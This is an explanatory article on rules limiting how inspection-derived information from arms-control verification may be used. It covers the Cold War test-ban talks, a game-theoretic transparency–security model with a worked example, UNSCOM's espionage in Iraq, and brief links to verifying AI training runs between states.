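# Limits on using inspection-derived information for coercive or commercial purposes

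## What are use limits on inspection information?

A use limit is a rule on what anyone may do with information learned through an inspection. Arms control treaties and similar agreements often let inspectors enter a site to check that its owner is complying. Inspectors inevitably learn more than they need for that check, and some of it would be valuable to an enemy, a negotiating opponent or a business rival. Diplomats have argued over this since the 1950s. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, where governments test companies' models and researchers are designing ways for states to inspect each other's computing centres.

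Inspectors might visit an ink factory that uses thiodiglycol, a solvent one chemical step away from mustard gas, to check that the company has put all of it into ink. After two days, they find that the stock matches the books. They have also learned where the tanks stand, which pipe feeds them, when the guards change shift, and which gate has a camera but no guard. They have seen the temperatures on the reactor panel and the customers' names on the drums in the loading bay.

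All of that is inspection-derived information, meaning anything learned through access granted for checking compliance, including things seen by accident. The guards' routine and the customer list are collateral information, which nobody needs to judge compliance. The layout is harder to classify, since an inspector who does not know where the pipes run cannot rule out a hidden one that carries solvent away. Sometimes the information needed to judge compliance is itself sensitive. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) gives the example of a treaty that bans a certain weapon from military bases. Verifying it requires each state to reveal where its bases are, which gives the other side a list of targets for a future war.

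### Targeting, coercion and commercial advantage

Ettore Greco, a researcher at an Italian foreign policy institute, wrote *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991) while diplomats in Geneva were still drafting the convention. Greco defines misuse of verification rights as their use for any purpose other than assessing compliance. This definition is broad, but most concerns are about three purposes.

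Targeting means choosing what to strike, sabotage or hack. Vaynman's list of bases is the clearest example. At the ink factory, the equivalent would be the feed pipe and the unwatched gate.

Coercion means threats, sanctions or leverage over something the agreement does not cover. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare their largest AI training runs and let monitors check the declarations. Those monitors might learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Suppose one bottleneck is an imported networking part. A government that threatened to cut off the part unless it won concessions on fishing rights would be using inspection information as leverage, even though it had attacked nothing and stolen no design.

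Using inspection information for commercial advantage means giving one firm's secrets to another firm, or to a state that wants to build up its own industry. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, notes that arms control treaties had seldom affected private industry, apart from rare cases such as inspections at missile plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention extended inspections to the chemical industry, and biological inspections could have reached further into private industry. In 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told a House subcommittee that drug companies feared for their trade secrets and reputations if the Biological Weapons Convention acquired inspections. The convention never acquired a standing inspection system, so those fears were not realized.

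These examples describe what a holder of inspection-derived information could do, and none is a proven case. Much of the argument over use limits is about how much weight to give that possibility before anyone has acted on it.

### Four kinds of protection

People who write inspection rules have four tools, and they often run them together under the word "confidentiality".

Minimisation means collecting only the information needed to judge compliance. It is the only tool that works before anyone has learned anything. Greco reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s model agreement for nuclear inspections tells the agency to keep information about facilities to the minimum its duties require. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons, used physical limits. The host could refuse entry to "sensitive points"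 it had named, keep the covers on shrouded objects, and keep inspectors out of containers less than two metres in any dimension. In return, its escorts had to declare whether whatever they kept from inspectors held any weapons limited by the treaty.

A confidentiality rule determines who may see or receive information. IAEA staff may not disclose industrial secrets that they learn on duty, and the agency may not pass what it obtains to any state, organisation or person. A scheme proposed alongside the 1991 draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention sorted information into four levels: open to the public, open to member states, restricted to the secretariat, and not allowed to leave the plant.

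A use limit governs what people who already hold inspection information lawfully may do with it. Greco's survey of existing arrangements found few such limits, and those it found were weak. In 1988 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed a principle that requests for inspections or information should be used "only for the purposes of the determination of compliance". As worded, the principle governs why a state requests information, but it is much less clear about what the state may later do with it. The treaty on conventional forces comes closer, with a clause about using inspection results "solely for the purposes of this Treaty". However, the clause only gives a joint committee of the member states the job of working out measures to that end, and does not itself forbid anything. The committee acts by consensus, so a state that was misusing the information could block a measure against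 it.

Remedies, the consequences of breaking these rules, applied mostly to individuals in the chemical draft. The organisation's Director-General would investigate leaks by staff, impose discipline and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission would settle disputes between a member state and the organisation, but the organisation would not be liable for breaches by its staff. Greco thought this part of the text too vague. He also found almost nothing in the draft on the duties of member states' own authorities, a gap that matters more for use limits because those authorities would handle much of the information.

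### The authorised reader

Secrecy rules are the oldest and most familiar of the four, but even strict ones can leave a government free to use what its own inspectors learn against the inspected country. The 1987 treaty by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles is an example. Its inspection protocol forbade inspectors, even after they left the job, to disclose what they had learned without the express permission of the inspecting party, which was the inspector's own government. An American inspector could not sell his notes to a newspaper, but the rule did not stop the US government from circulating them to the people who drew up target lists. The same was true on the Soviet side.

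According to Vaynman, American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted. This is good evidence that the two states collected intelligence under cover of inspection rights, but it is not evidence that either used that intelligence for an attack or a threat.

A confidentiality rule does not fully cover onward transfer or derivative use. Onward transfer is the passing of information from the body that collected it to another agency, state or firm. A confidentiality rule can forbid such transfers or permit them to named recipients, but it does not limit what those recipients then do with the information. Derivative use is acting on information without disclosing it. For example, an official who is authorised to read an inspection report may use it to decide where to point a satellite, which does not breach confidentiality because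 no one else has seen the report.

Who counts as an authorised reader depends on who sends the inspectors. Under the missile treaty, the readers were the two rival governments. The IAEA, an international body in Vienna, runs safeguards, which are checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how its inspectors measure material at declared sites, verify the layout of facilities and rely on surveillance there. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does the equivalent work for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on experts lent by governments, an arrangement that ended in accusations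 of spying. National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test what AI models can do and are part of a government, so the state is the reader from the start.

A use limit restricts what people may do with inspection information, which can allow more people to read it. Limiting access to almost nobody would protect the information, but an inspection body that shares its findings with no one cannot reassure anyone. Greco reports that the IAEA had kept secrets well, with few cases of alleged misconduct and none very significant, but that by 1991 it was criticized for telling the world too little about the spread of nuclear weapons. Use limits are hard to enforce because misuse is less visible than a leak. A leaked document turns up somewhere, but a general rarely explains how he found a target.

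### Where enforcement ends and misuse begins

Inspections are meant to find breaches and let the other parties respond, so a state that is penalized for cheating has no grievance against the inspectors. Greco's definition of misuse, read literally, would count the penalty as misuse, because it allows inspection rights to be used only for *assessing* compliance, and imposing a penalty is a further step. A workable use limit has to permit such penalties while still blocking other steps that closely resemble them.

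In the AI agreement that Daley proposes, the parties would settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. The consequences would rise by degrees, from closer inspection to suspension of the access that each side gives the other to its markets. Closing a market would therefore be enforcement if it answered an undeclared training run, but coercion if a government did it to win a dispute over fishing rights. The difference depends on whether a breach occurred, who had the authority to find that it occurred, and whether the parties had agreed to this response. A rule that allows use "for compliance purposes only" leaves all of these open, so a use limit has to name the consequences it permits.

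Force is the hardest of them. Suppose that inspectors find a hidden workshop and report it as a breach, and a rival state bombs it the following month. The rival will call this enforcement, the bombed state will call it targeting with the inspectors' help, and if the agreement doesn't mention force, each can read the text its own way. A smaller difficulty arises if the inspectors at the ink factory find barrels of illegally buried waste, which has nothing to do with mustard gas. Most people would want the environment ministry to hear of it. But telling the ministry is misuse under Greco's definition, and a factory owner who expects inspectors to report every offence they happen to find has a reason to show them less.

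### "Only eat mice"

The Soviet Union objected to inspection as espionage well before any inspections took place. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange military information and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Khrushchev told him that this was little more than a means of acquiring intelligence, as Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador, recorded in his *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955). Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower meant that such photographs could calm fears in peacetime, but he had also conceded the Soviet point that the same photographs were useful as intelligence.

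The argument was most intense over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In the early 1960s it usually proposed 20 visits a year. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces that number to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three visits a year.

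Kennedy tried to ease the fear of espionage in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, which he wrote in December 1962 and released in January 1963. He offered to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled to a site, which was a form of minimisation. He also promised not to let the arrangements become "mixed up" with any national desire to seek other information about the Soviet Union. This promise was an early use limit, but no text bound his successors to it and there was no remedy if an agency ignored it.

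By April 1963 the gap had narrowed to three inspections against seven. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, cited both figures in a joint letter to Khrushchev and suggested a quota spread over several years (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered six or even five. Daley treats the two numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, a description that fits the later bargaining better than the original figure of 20.

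Khrushchev ended the haggling over inspections in July by refusing to accept even one. Days before the final talks, American and British officials had agreed to draft a paper on the "possibility of inspections without espionage", according to the State Department's *Telegram 233 from London, July 12*. But when Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, assured Khrushchev in the Kremlin that the United States had no thought of spying, Khrushchev compared him to a cat that promises to eat only the mice and not the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would have the bacon as soon as the man turned his head, according to the account Harriman cabled in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

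The records suggest that this was more than a bargaining pose. A year earlier, the American ambassador in Moscow had described Khrushchev as obsessed with the idea that the West wanted to locate his missiles, in a cable reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on those talks. Besides this fear of targeting, Khrushchev had another worry, which Burr and Montford quote from his memoirs. Inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position", and a rival can use such knowledge to apply pressure without firing a weapon. American motives were also broader than Kennedy's letter made out. Eisenhower's government had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society to outside observers.

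The comprehensive ban failed partly because of the espionage objection, but the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing. No inspections took place, so nobody could find out whether inspectors would misuse what they learned. The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which required no on-site inspections, and allowed underground testing to continue.

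## Why can inspection make an attack easier?

Khrushchev reasonably feared that inspectors would help an enemy choose targets. What inspectors learn can make an attack cheaper and more likely to succeed. Even a government that never attacks can use this information to build weapons suited to its rival's weak points.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money if they agreed to limit their arms and inspectors could catch cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this because of a transparency–security trade-off. Access that reveals cheating may also reveal weaknesses, and sometimes any access sufficient to reassure one side would be unsafe for the other.

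### The model

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, a host that might arm and a monitor that might watch it. They dispute something they can divide, such as territory or influence. In each round, the monitor either offers a division or takes a costly action that preserves its power and ends the game. That action could be an invasion, a limited strike, help for a coup, sanctions or a matching arms build-up. After an offer, the host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. A refusal also ends in conflict. If the host accepts, it chooses whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs money and may fail. Everyone learns of a success at once, but the monitor notices a failed attempt only with a certain probability, called the detection chance.

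Opening up to inspection raises the chance of detection. It may also make a conflict turn out better for the monitor and worse for the host, because inspectors can recruit sources, identify targets or find out how weak the host's forces are.

Without a deal, the host tries to arm and stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Its aim is not to hide the arming, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix, since the monitor already assumes that it is arming. A state that turns inspectors away is therefore not necessarily cheating, although American officials concluded that Iraq was.

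A deal gives the host a better share of whatever is in dispute, and in return the host does not arm. For a deal with inspections, two conditions must hold. They are simplest to write for the case in which the two sides would otherwise fight and openness gives the monitor an advantage:

- δ is the value today of one unit received in the next round.
- k is the cost of an attempt to arm, and λ is its chance of success.
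- τ is the detection chance.
- N is what conflict would be worth to the host once it had armed.
- M(τ) and H(τ) are what conflict would be worth to the monitor and the unarmed host at that level of openness, and H₀ is the host's value while closed.
- T = 1/(1 − δ) is the total that the two sides can divide over all rounds.
- S = T − M(τ) − H(τ) is what they save by not fighting.

The transparency requirement is that cheating must not pay:

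δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ[N − H(τ)] − k

The left side is the chance that the host's arming is discovered, multiplied by the most the host could lose as a result. The right side is what the host could expect to gain by arming in secret, minus the cost.

The security requirement is that the monitor must not prefer to exploit what it has seen:

1 + δM(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)H₀] ≤ T

Each side has a way out of the deal. The monitor can attack while the host is open, and the host can expel the inspectors and then arm. The total has to be large enough to give both of them at least what they could get by leaving. (The 1 is the value of the current round, which the two sides have already divided.)

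Coe and Vaynman conclude from these conditions that if openness has no effect on a conflict, some deal is always possible, however tempted the host is to cheat, and monitoring never needs to be perfect. If openness helps the monitor, a deal is possible only if some chance of detection is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the host. When no level meets both requirements, letting the two sides negotiate over how many sites to open does not help. In a version of the model where both states can arm and monitor, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent a deal.

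### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now, so a dispute worth 1 per round is worth 10 in total. An attempt to arm lowers the host's payoff by 0.2 and has a 0.3 chance of success. Once the host had armed, conflict would be worth 8 to it. While the host is unarmed and closed to inspection, conflict would be worth 5 to the monitor and 2 to the host, and the fighting would destroy the remaining 3 of the 10.

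Without a deal, the host could expect about 5.3 from arming in peace, and the monitor would want at least the 5 it could get by fighting. These claims add up to 10.3, but only about 9.5 is left to share after the expected cost of arming, so the two sides fight.

Suppose the monitor relies on spies and satellites, which give it a detection chance of 0.2. An attempt to arm is discovered if it succeeds (probability 0.3) or if it fails and the monitor notices (probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), so the total chance of discovery is 0.44. The host could lose up to 3 if discovered, which makes the deterrent 0.9 × 0.44 × 3 ≈ 1.19. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 − 2) − 0.2 = 1.42. Because the temptation is larger, the host would cheat, and the monitor, knowing this, offers nothing.

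A detection chance of about 0.32 would be enough to deter the host, and inspectors could provide it. If the inspectors learned nothing of military value, the deal would go ahead.

Now suppose that each added unit of detection chance moves 5/3 of conflict value from the host to the monitor, so that ten extra percentage points of detection move about 0.17. The host then needs closer watching, because the monitor's stronger position entitles it to a larger share of any deal, which makes arming more attractive to the host. A deal holds once the detection chance reaches about 0.36, and even perfect detection would be safe.

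If each unit moves 6, no detection chance prevents both cheating and an attack. Above 0.44, the monitor would rather attack than accept the most the host could leave it. At 0.44, the host would still cheat, because the deterrent is worth 1.64 and the temptation 1.80.

| Conflict value moved to the monitor per unit of detection chance | Lowest detection chance that deters cheating | Highest detection chance that is safe for the host | Is a deal possible? |
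|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 1 | Yes |
| 5/3 | 0.36 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 | Only in that narrow range |
| 6 | None in the safe range | 0.44 | No |

### Why a promise is not enough

The first column of the table shows the slope of the trade-off, which an effective use limit lowers. If a rule prevented the monitor from gaining a third of the military value of inspections, a slope of 6 would fall to 4 and a deal would become possible. The inspectors would catch as much cheating as before, but their government would gain less from what else they saw.

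A promise not to misuse the information does not change the slope. In the example, the host can leave the monitor at most 6.42, because if it kept any less for itself, it would do better to expel the inspectors and arm. At a slope of 6 and a detection chance of 0.5, an attack is worth 6.8 to the monitor, which is more than the host can leave it. The attack is worth just as much if the monitor has sworn never to use inspection reports for targeting, because a monitor that decides to attack has already decided to break the agreement and has no reason to keep that one clause. The host can work this out too, so it refuses inspections.

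This is a commitment problem. The monitor would benefit from binding itself, because the host would then open up, but the monitor has no way to do so. Kennedy's promise about inspections had this weakness. Even if it was sincere, Khrushchev had to consider what an American government would do if it one day wanted a war.

A rule can lower the slope by preventing the monitor from getting the information or by penalizing its use. In Coe and Vaynman's game the second is impossible, because conflict ends the game and nobody is left to punish the monitor. In the real world, other states might punish it. If they could be relied on to impose a loss of 0.5 on an attacker that had used inspection data, the attack in the example would be worth 6.3 and the host would be safe at that level of openness. But the penalty has to remain enforceable after the agreement collapses, which would be difficult for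 a treaty body whose members include the attacker.

The host must also be able to verify that the limit works, which Vaynman calls "demonstrable control" in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and how long she stays, but it cannot control where she looks or know what she remembers, even if it confiscates her notes. It can fix the resolution and line of sight of a mounted camera. But to prove that a device collects only the agreed data, the monitor may have to reveal how the device works, which could expose the monitor's own secrets. Old, well-understood equipment is often better for this reason.

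Another option is to give access to a third party that reports only whether the host is complying. In principle, this removes the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman note that it can fail if the monitor doubts that the third party would report cheating, or if the host suspects that its enemy has placed spies in the third party's teams, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM in Iraq.

The model leaves out some things that matter for use limits. It does not cover a company that loses a trade secret to a competitor, unless the loss also shifts power between states. In the model, both sides also know how severe the trade-off is. In practice they may disagree, and a monitor that underestimates the host's fear will mistake the host's caution for a sign of guilt.

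### The evidence from past negotiations

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what spies could see. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring guns. Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice. Limits on these forces would have required inspectors like those the Allies had used in defeated Germany.

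Britain refused to admit inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the Admiralty considered acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was partly worried about France, whose security against Germany it had guaranteed in the Treaty of Locarno. If French inspectors saw how little Britain had to back the guarantee, they would stop believing in it. Only a limit on what inspectors saw could have helped, because the damage would have come from France knowing about the shortage, even if it never used the information.

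A similar problem affects nuclear deterrence. In *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2012) warns that more openness could sometimes set off an arms build-up or make nuclear use more likely. Acton also criticises disarmament advocates for treating openness as good in itself.

Coe and Vaynman collected internal Cold War documents in which officials weigh the trade-off. In 1951 the CIA studied a proposed census of American and Soviet forces. It concluded that thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets, and it tried to work out which side would gain more from "collateral" information. It expected the United States to gain more from information on general conditions in the country, because Soviet society was so closed, but it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" on atomic research. A secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control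 and Disarmament Agency identified military vulnerability as the main Soviet objection to inspection, since access to Soviet territory might give the Americans more targets for a strike on Soviet forces.

Two comparisons show whether the outcome changed when the trade-off did. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American plants either. The two countries later agreed on limits in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in 1972. By then American satellites could count missile silos, so the agreement needed no inspectors. It limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the missiles themselves.

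The other comparison is between two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the demand when officials considered that Soviet teams would be able to inspect American factories too. Critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a cereal plant. In the second round the Americans proposed monitoring one factory on each side, with a sensor at the Soviet plant's gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a similar permitted one. The treaty followed in 1987.

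The documents are good evidence that officials saw the trade-off and acted on it. Many were secret, so they were not simply excuses written for the public. The paired comparisons are weaker evidence because other things also changed. Between 1964 and 1972 the Soviet Union moved its military missiles into hardened silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed on surface pads. This made the two much easier to tell apart, however good the satellites were. The Soviet Union also had another reason to refuse the freeze in 1964, which was that it had fewer weapons and a freeze would have kept it behind.

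According to the abstract of *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman calculated this from a dataset on national military capabilities, adjusted for inflation. The figure measures how large the arms races were, not the share of military spending that the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman infer from it that the trade-off explains a substantial part of all failures to control arms. This is plausible, but three settings chosen for their variety cannot show how large that part is. No one measured the severity of the trade-off independently of the negotiations, so there is also a risk of circular reasoning, where the trade-off is judged severe because talks failed or mild because they succeeded.

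### When secrets share a building

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when inspectors need to see something that is small, quick to make or similar to civilian equipment, and that is kept near other secrets. They compare two possible nuclear bans. A ban on making the uranium or plutonium for bombs would require inspecting reactors and processing plants, which are large, few and slow. A ban on turning this material into weapons would require inspecting many military bases, because a small team could do the work quickly and pass it off as testing ordinary explosives.

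The risk also depends on how widely industry uses the technology being inspected. Civilian and military nuclear plants can look the same from outside, so inspectors have to go inside to tell them apart. But nuclear plants are usually separate from other industry and from most military forces, so an inspector who sees everything in a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal their nuclear industry's secrets. They did not raise any danger to their conventional forces, and they saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

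Satellites became much harder to inspect safely. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both superpowers relied on satellites for navigation, intelligence and communications. They repeatedly tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify because so many other space systems could attack satellites, and that the information disclosed by inspecting them could create an "unacceptable risk". AI computing hardware, which civilian and military users share, poses the same difficulty.

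A use limit is most useful when sensitive items are everywhere, but it is also hardest to enforce then. Covering all the items may leave nothing to inspect, so the host depends more on restricting what inspectors do afterwards. But misuse is even harder to trace when information about a widely used component can be used in so many ways.

### Would spies find it out anyway?

Inspections sometimes add little to what states already learn from satellites and agents. If commercial satellite images show where a base is, inspectors give away no secret by confirming its location. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* makes this point about small satellites, which have become so cheap and numerous that many facts a host might once have hidden are now public.

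The objection does not defeat the model, because the model counts only the information that inspection adds. What spies can already find out is part of the monitor's position before inspections begin. If spies can find out enough to deter cheating, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors, as states did over battleships and missile silos. States need inspections when spying can't reveal enough, and in those cases inspectors are more likely to see something new. What they see need not be a complete secret to be useful. As *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* explains, a host may now fear that a harmless-looking detail will become valuable once its rival's AI tools combine it with data from other sources.

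Spying is also a flawed substitute for inspection because a government that catches a cheat through an agent or an intercepted message may be unable to say so without losing the source. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this fear often stops states from revealing violations they have detected, so the cheat goes unpunished. Relying on satellites carries a similar risk. In 1979 American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of their reconnaissance satellites, and congressional leaders questioned whether the United States could still verify the second strategic arms agreement.

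Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organisation that can receive, analyse and act on intelligence without exposing its source. They find that after the IAEA became better at protecting such material, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The second finding calls for some caution because nobody has a full list of the facilities that states are trying to hide. Another drawback of the arrangement is that governments that supply secret intelligence gain quiet influence over what the organisation investigates. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) also sees risks for both intelligence agencies and verification bodies in sharing intelligence, but considers it critical to effective verification.

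Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken an agreement by showing how common and how dangerous they are, which gives other states a reason to break the rules too. They find that states which enforce the rules and understand this danger publicise violations selectively. A use limit that required inspectors to publish every violation would therefore have drawbacks, even for states that comply.

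### Could domestic politics explain the failures?

Earlier scholars of arms control knew that fear of espionage sometimes got in the way of a treaty, but several put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman place Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) in this group. On this view, the main fight was inside each capital, above all Washington, between people who wanted an agreement and people who demanded more verification than the other side would accept.

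Coe and Vaynman reply that this argument depends on the trade-off. If inspections had revealed only cheating, the Soviet Union could have accepted whatever level of inspection the most suspicious American senator demanded, leaving the senator with no objection. The two sides could not settle the argument this way because intrusive inspections were dangerous.

This answer is good where the sceptics sincerely wanted verification, but weaker where they did not want a treaty at all. Perfectly safe inspections would not have won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep testing nuclear weapons. Some American proposals were also insincere. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

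Politics also played a part in the missile treaty of 1987, one of their best cases. The perceived danger of inspection fell partly because Gorbachev's side won an argument with its own military. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were, and "all that shame". The political leaders outvoted him. They believed that the armed forces were hiding incompetence more than military secrets, and that inspections would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power. A ban on using inspection reports for targeting would not have addressed the general's fear of embarrassment, though it might have reassured a government that feared an attack.

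## How did espionage under cover of inspection damage the disarmament of Iraq?

Unlike the Soviet Union, which could turn inspectors away when it feared what they might learn, Iraq had to accept them because it had just lost a war over Kuwait. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The resolution assigned the nuclear checks to the IAEA and the rest to UNSCOM, according to a chronology by the Arms Control Association. Economic sanctions would continue until the weapons were gone.

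UNSCOM destroyed large stocks of weapons, but the United States also used it to spy on Iraq. The US government confirmed one eavesdropping operation that UNSCOM's leaders knew about, and unnamed officials told a newspaper about another that was carried out without the leaders' knowledge. A former inspector also believes that American planners chose targets for the December 1998 air strikes using what his teams had learned, but he has not proved it.

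### An agency that had to borrow

UNSCOM was originally meant to check Iraq's own declarations. By the summer of 1991 Iraq was clearly hiding much of what it owned, and UNSCOM needed people who could work out where. Scott Ritter's *Yale-UN Oral History* (1998) describes how he joined in September 1991, having just left the US Marines as an intelligence officer, to set up a unit for assessing information. The United Nations employed nobody who could read photographs from a U-2 spy plane. In FRONTLINE's *what UNSCOM Achieved*, an interview for an American television series, Ritter points out that professionals in this field work for intelligence organisations, so UNSCOM had to recruit them there. They were supposed to take orders only from UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus.

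The U-2 was also on loan. UNSCOM chose the places to photograph, and a US Air Force crew flew the plane from Saudi Arabia. The film went to Washington, where American interpreters examined it and sent UNSCOM prints and written reports. The United States paid for all of this and could study everything on the film, including material unrelated to banned weapons.

Inspectors' own observations also passed through national governments. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office in Bahrain called Gateway, which briefed inspection teams before they entered Iraq and helped debrief them afterwards. The results went to the four governments, whose analysts sent their conclusions back to UNSCOM. Yet inspectors had to sign a contract never to reveal their data to their own governments or the public, Ekeus said in Colum Lynch's *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (*Boston Globe*,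 1999). That rule means little if an inspector's own government takes part in the debriefing. A senior American official told reporters in January 1999 that Americans on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM, but that Washington had "of course" debriefed them afterwards (Gellman, *Washington Post*, 1999).

Borrowed intelligence did help UNSCOM find things. In 1995, unhappy with the CIA's analysis, it began taking U-2 film to Israel, with American permission. An Israeli tip led divers to dozens of missile gyroscopes that Iraq had dumped in the Tigris, according to FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam* (1999). Ritter thought that without Israel the inspectors would have run out of leads by the end of 1995. Israel gained too, because this onward transfer let it see American pictures of Iraq, an enemy that had hit it with missiles four years earlier.

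### Listening to the president's guards

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq concealed its weapons. TIME reported that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization hid the weapons. The same organizations guarded Saddam, so anyone who eavesdropped on them to find weapons would also learn how they protected him.

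From February 1996, a team at UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters used commercial scanners to listen to the guards' radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies. British and Israeli analysts helped interpret the recordings. Lynch reports that the United States supplied the scanners, while TIME reports that Israel did. When Ritter's inspectors arrived at a site unannounced, the U-2 watched from above for suspicious movements while the scanners picked up the Iraqis' radio traffic.

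UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation, and the US government confirmed it in January 1999 after the press exposed it. As long as the inspectors used the recordings to look for weapons, they were doing the job the Security Council had given them. But the collateral information was dangerous. Ritter told Lynch that his team would "dump" anything it found about Saddam's personal safety. Iraq had no way to check this, and it had reason to fear some of the people involved. Ritter told FRONTLINE that the CIA planners who helped him came from the branch of the agency that also plots coups. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999) cites an account of a botched CIA operation to overthrow Saddam that ended in June 1996, a few months after the scanners started work.

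Iraq's weapons and the president's security were closely connected, as an incident one night in September 1997 showed. An UNSCOM biologist, Diane Seaman, had seized briefcases from two men at a food laboratory. The briefcases contained papers from the Special Security Organization about a toxin that Iraq had once made into a weapon. Fourteen UNSCOM vehicles then set out for the organisation's offices in the presidential palace area. A guard raised his loaded gun at Ritter's car, and the inspectors never reached the building. They were following a real lead, but they were also driving towards the president's home after dark, led by a former American intelligence officer. Iraq accused the Americans of spying and expelled them, and they returned only after Russia had intervened.

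The operation changed in 1998, although the participants dispute how. Ritter told Lynch that the United States pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw their support, took over the listening with the approval of UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian Richard Butler, and stopped sharing the results. Butler called this "completely false". The unnamed officials who spoke to TIME gave a milder account, in which it was becoming dangerous for inspectors to carry the scanners in backpacks, and the British were tired of listening to thousands of hours of tape, 99% of it useless. They said American military intelligence officers therefore entered Iraq as UNSCOM staff in March 1998 and planted automatic devices that sent signals by satellite to Fort Meade, Maryland, the headquarters of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government.

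Press accounts at the time disagreed about which agency planted the devices and how many there were. Whether UNSCOM received the results matters more to the question of misuse. Ritter said that UNSCOM had not received a single briefing by the time he resigned in August. He also told Vest and Madsen that an Australian operator in Baghdad had complained to him of a huge volume of data and no feedback. Both claims come from Ritter, so the second does not confirm the first. If he was right, the Americans had turned a tool for finding weapons into an ordinary spying operation without having to change its targets.

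### The relay stations

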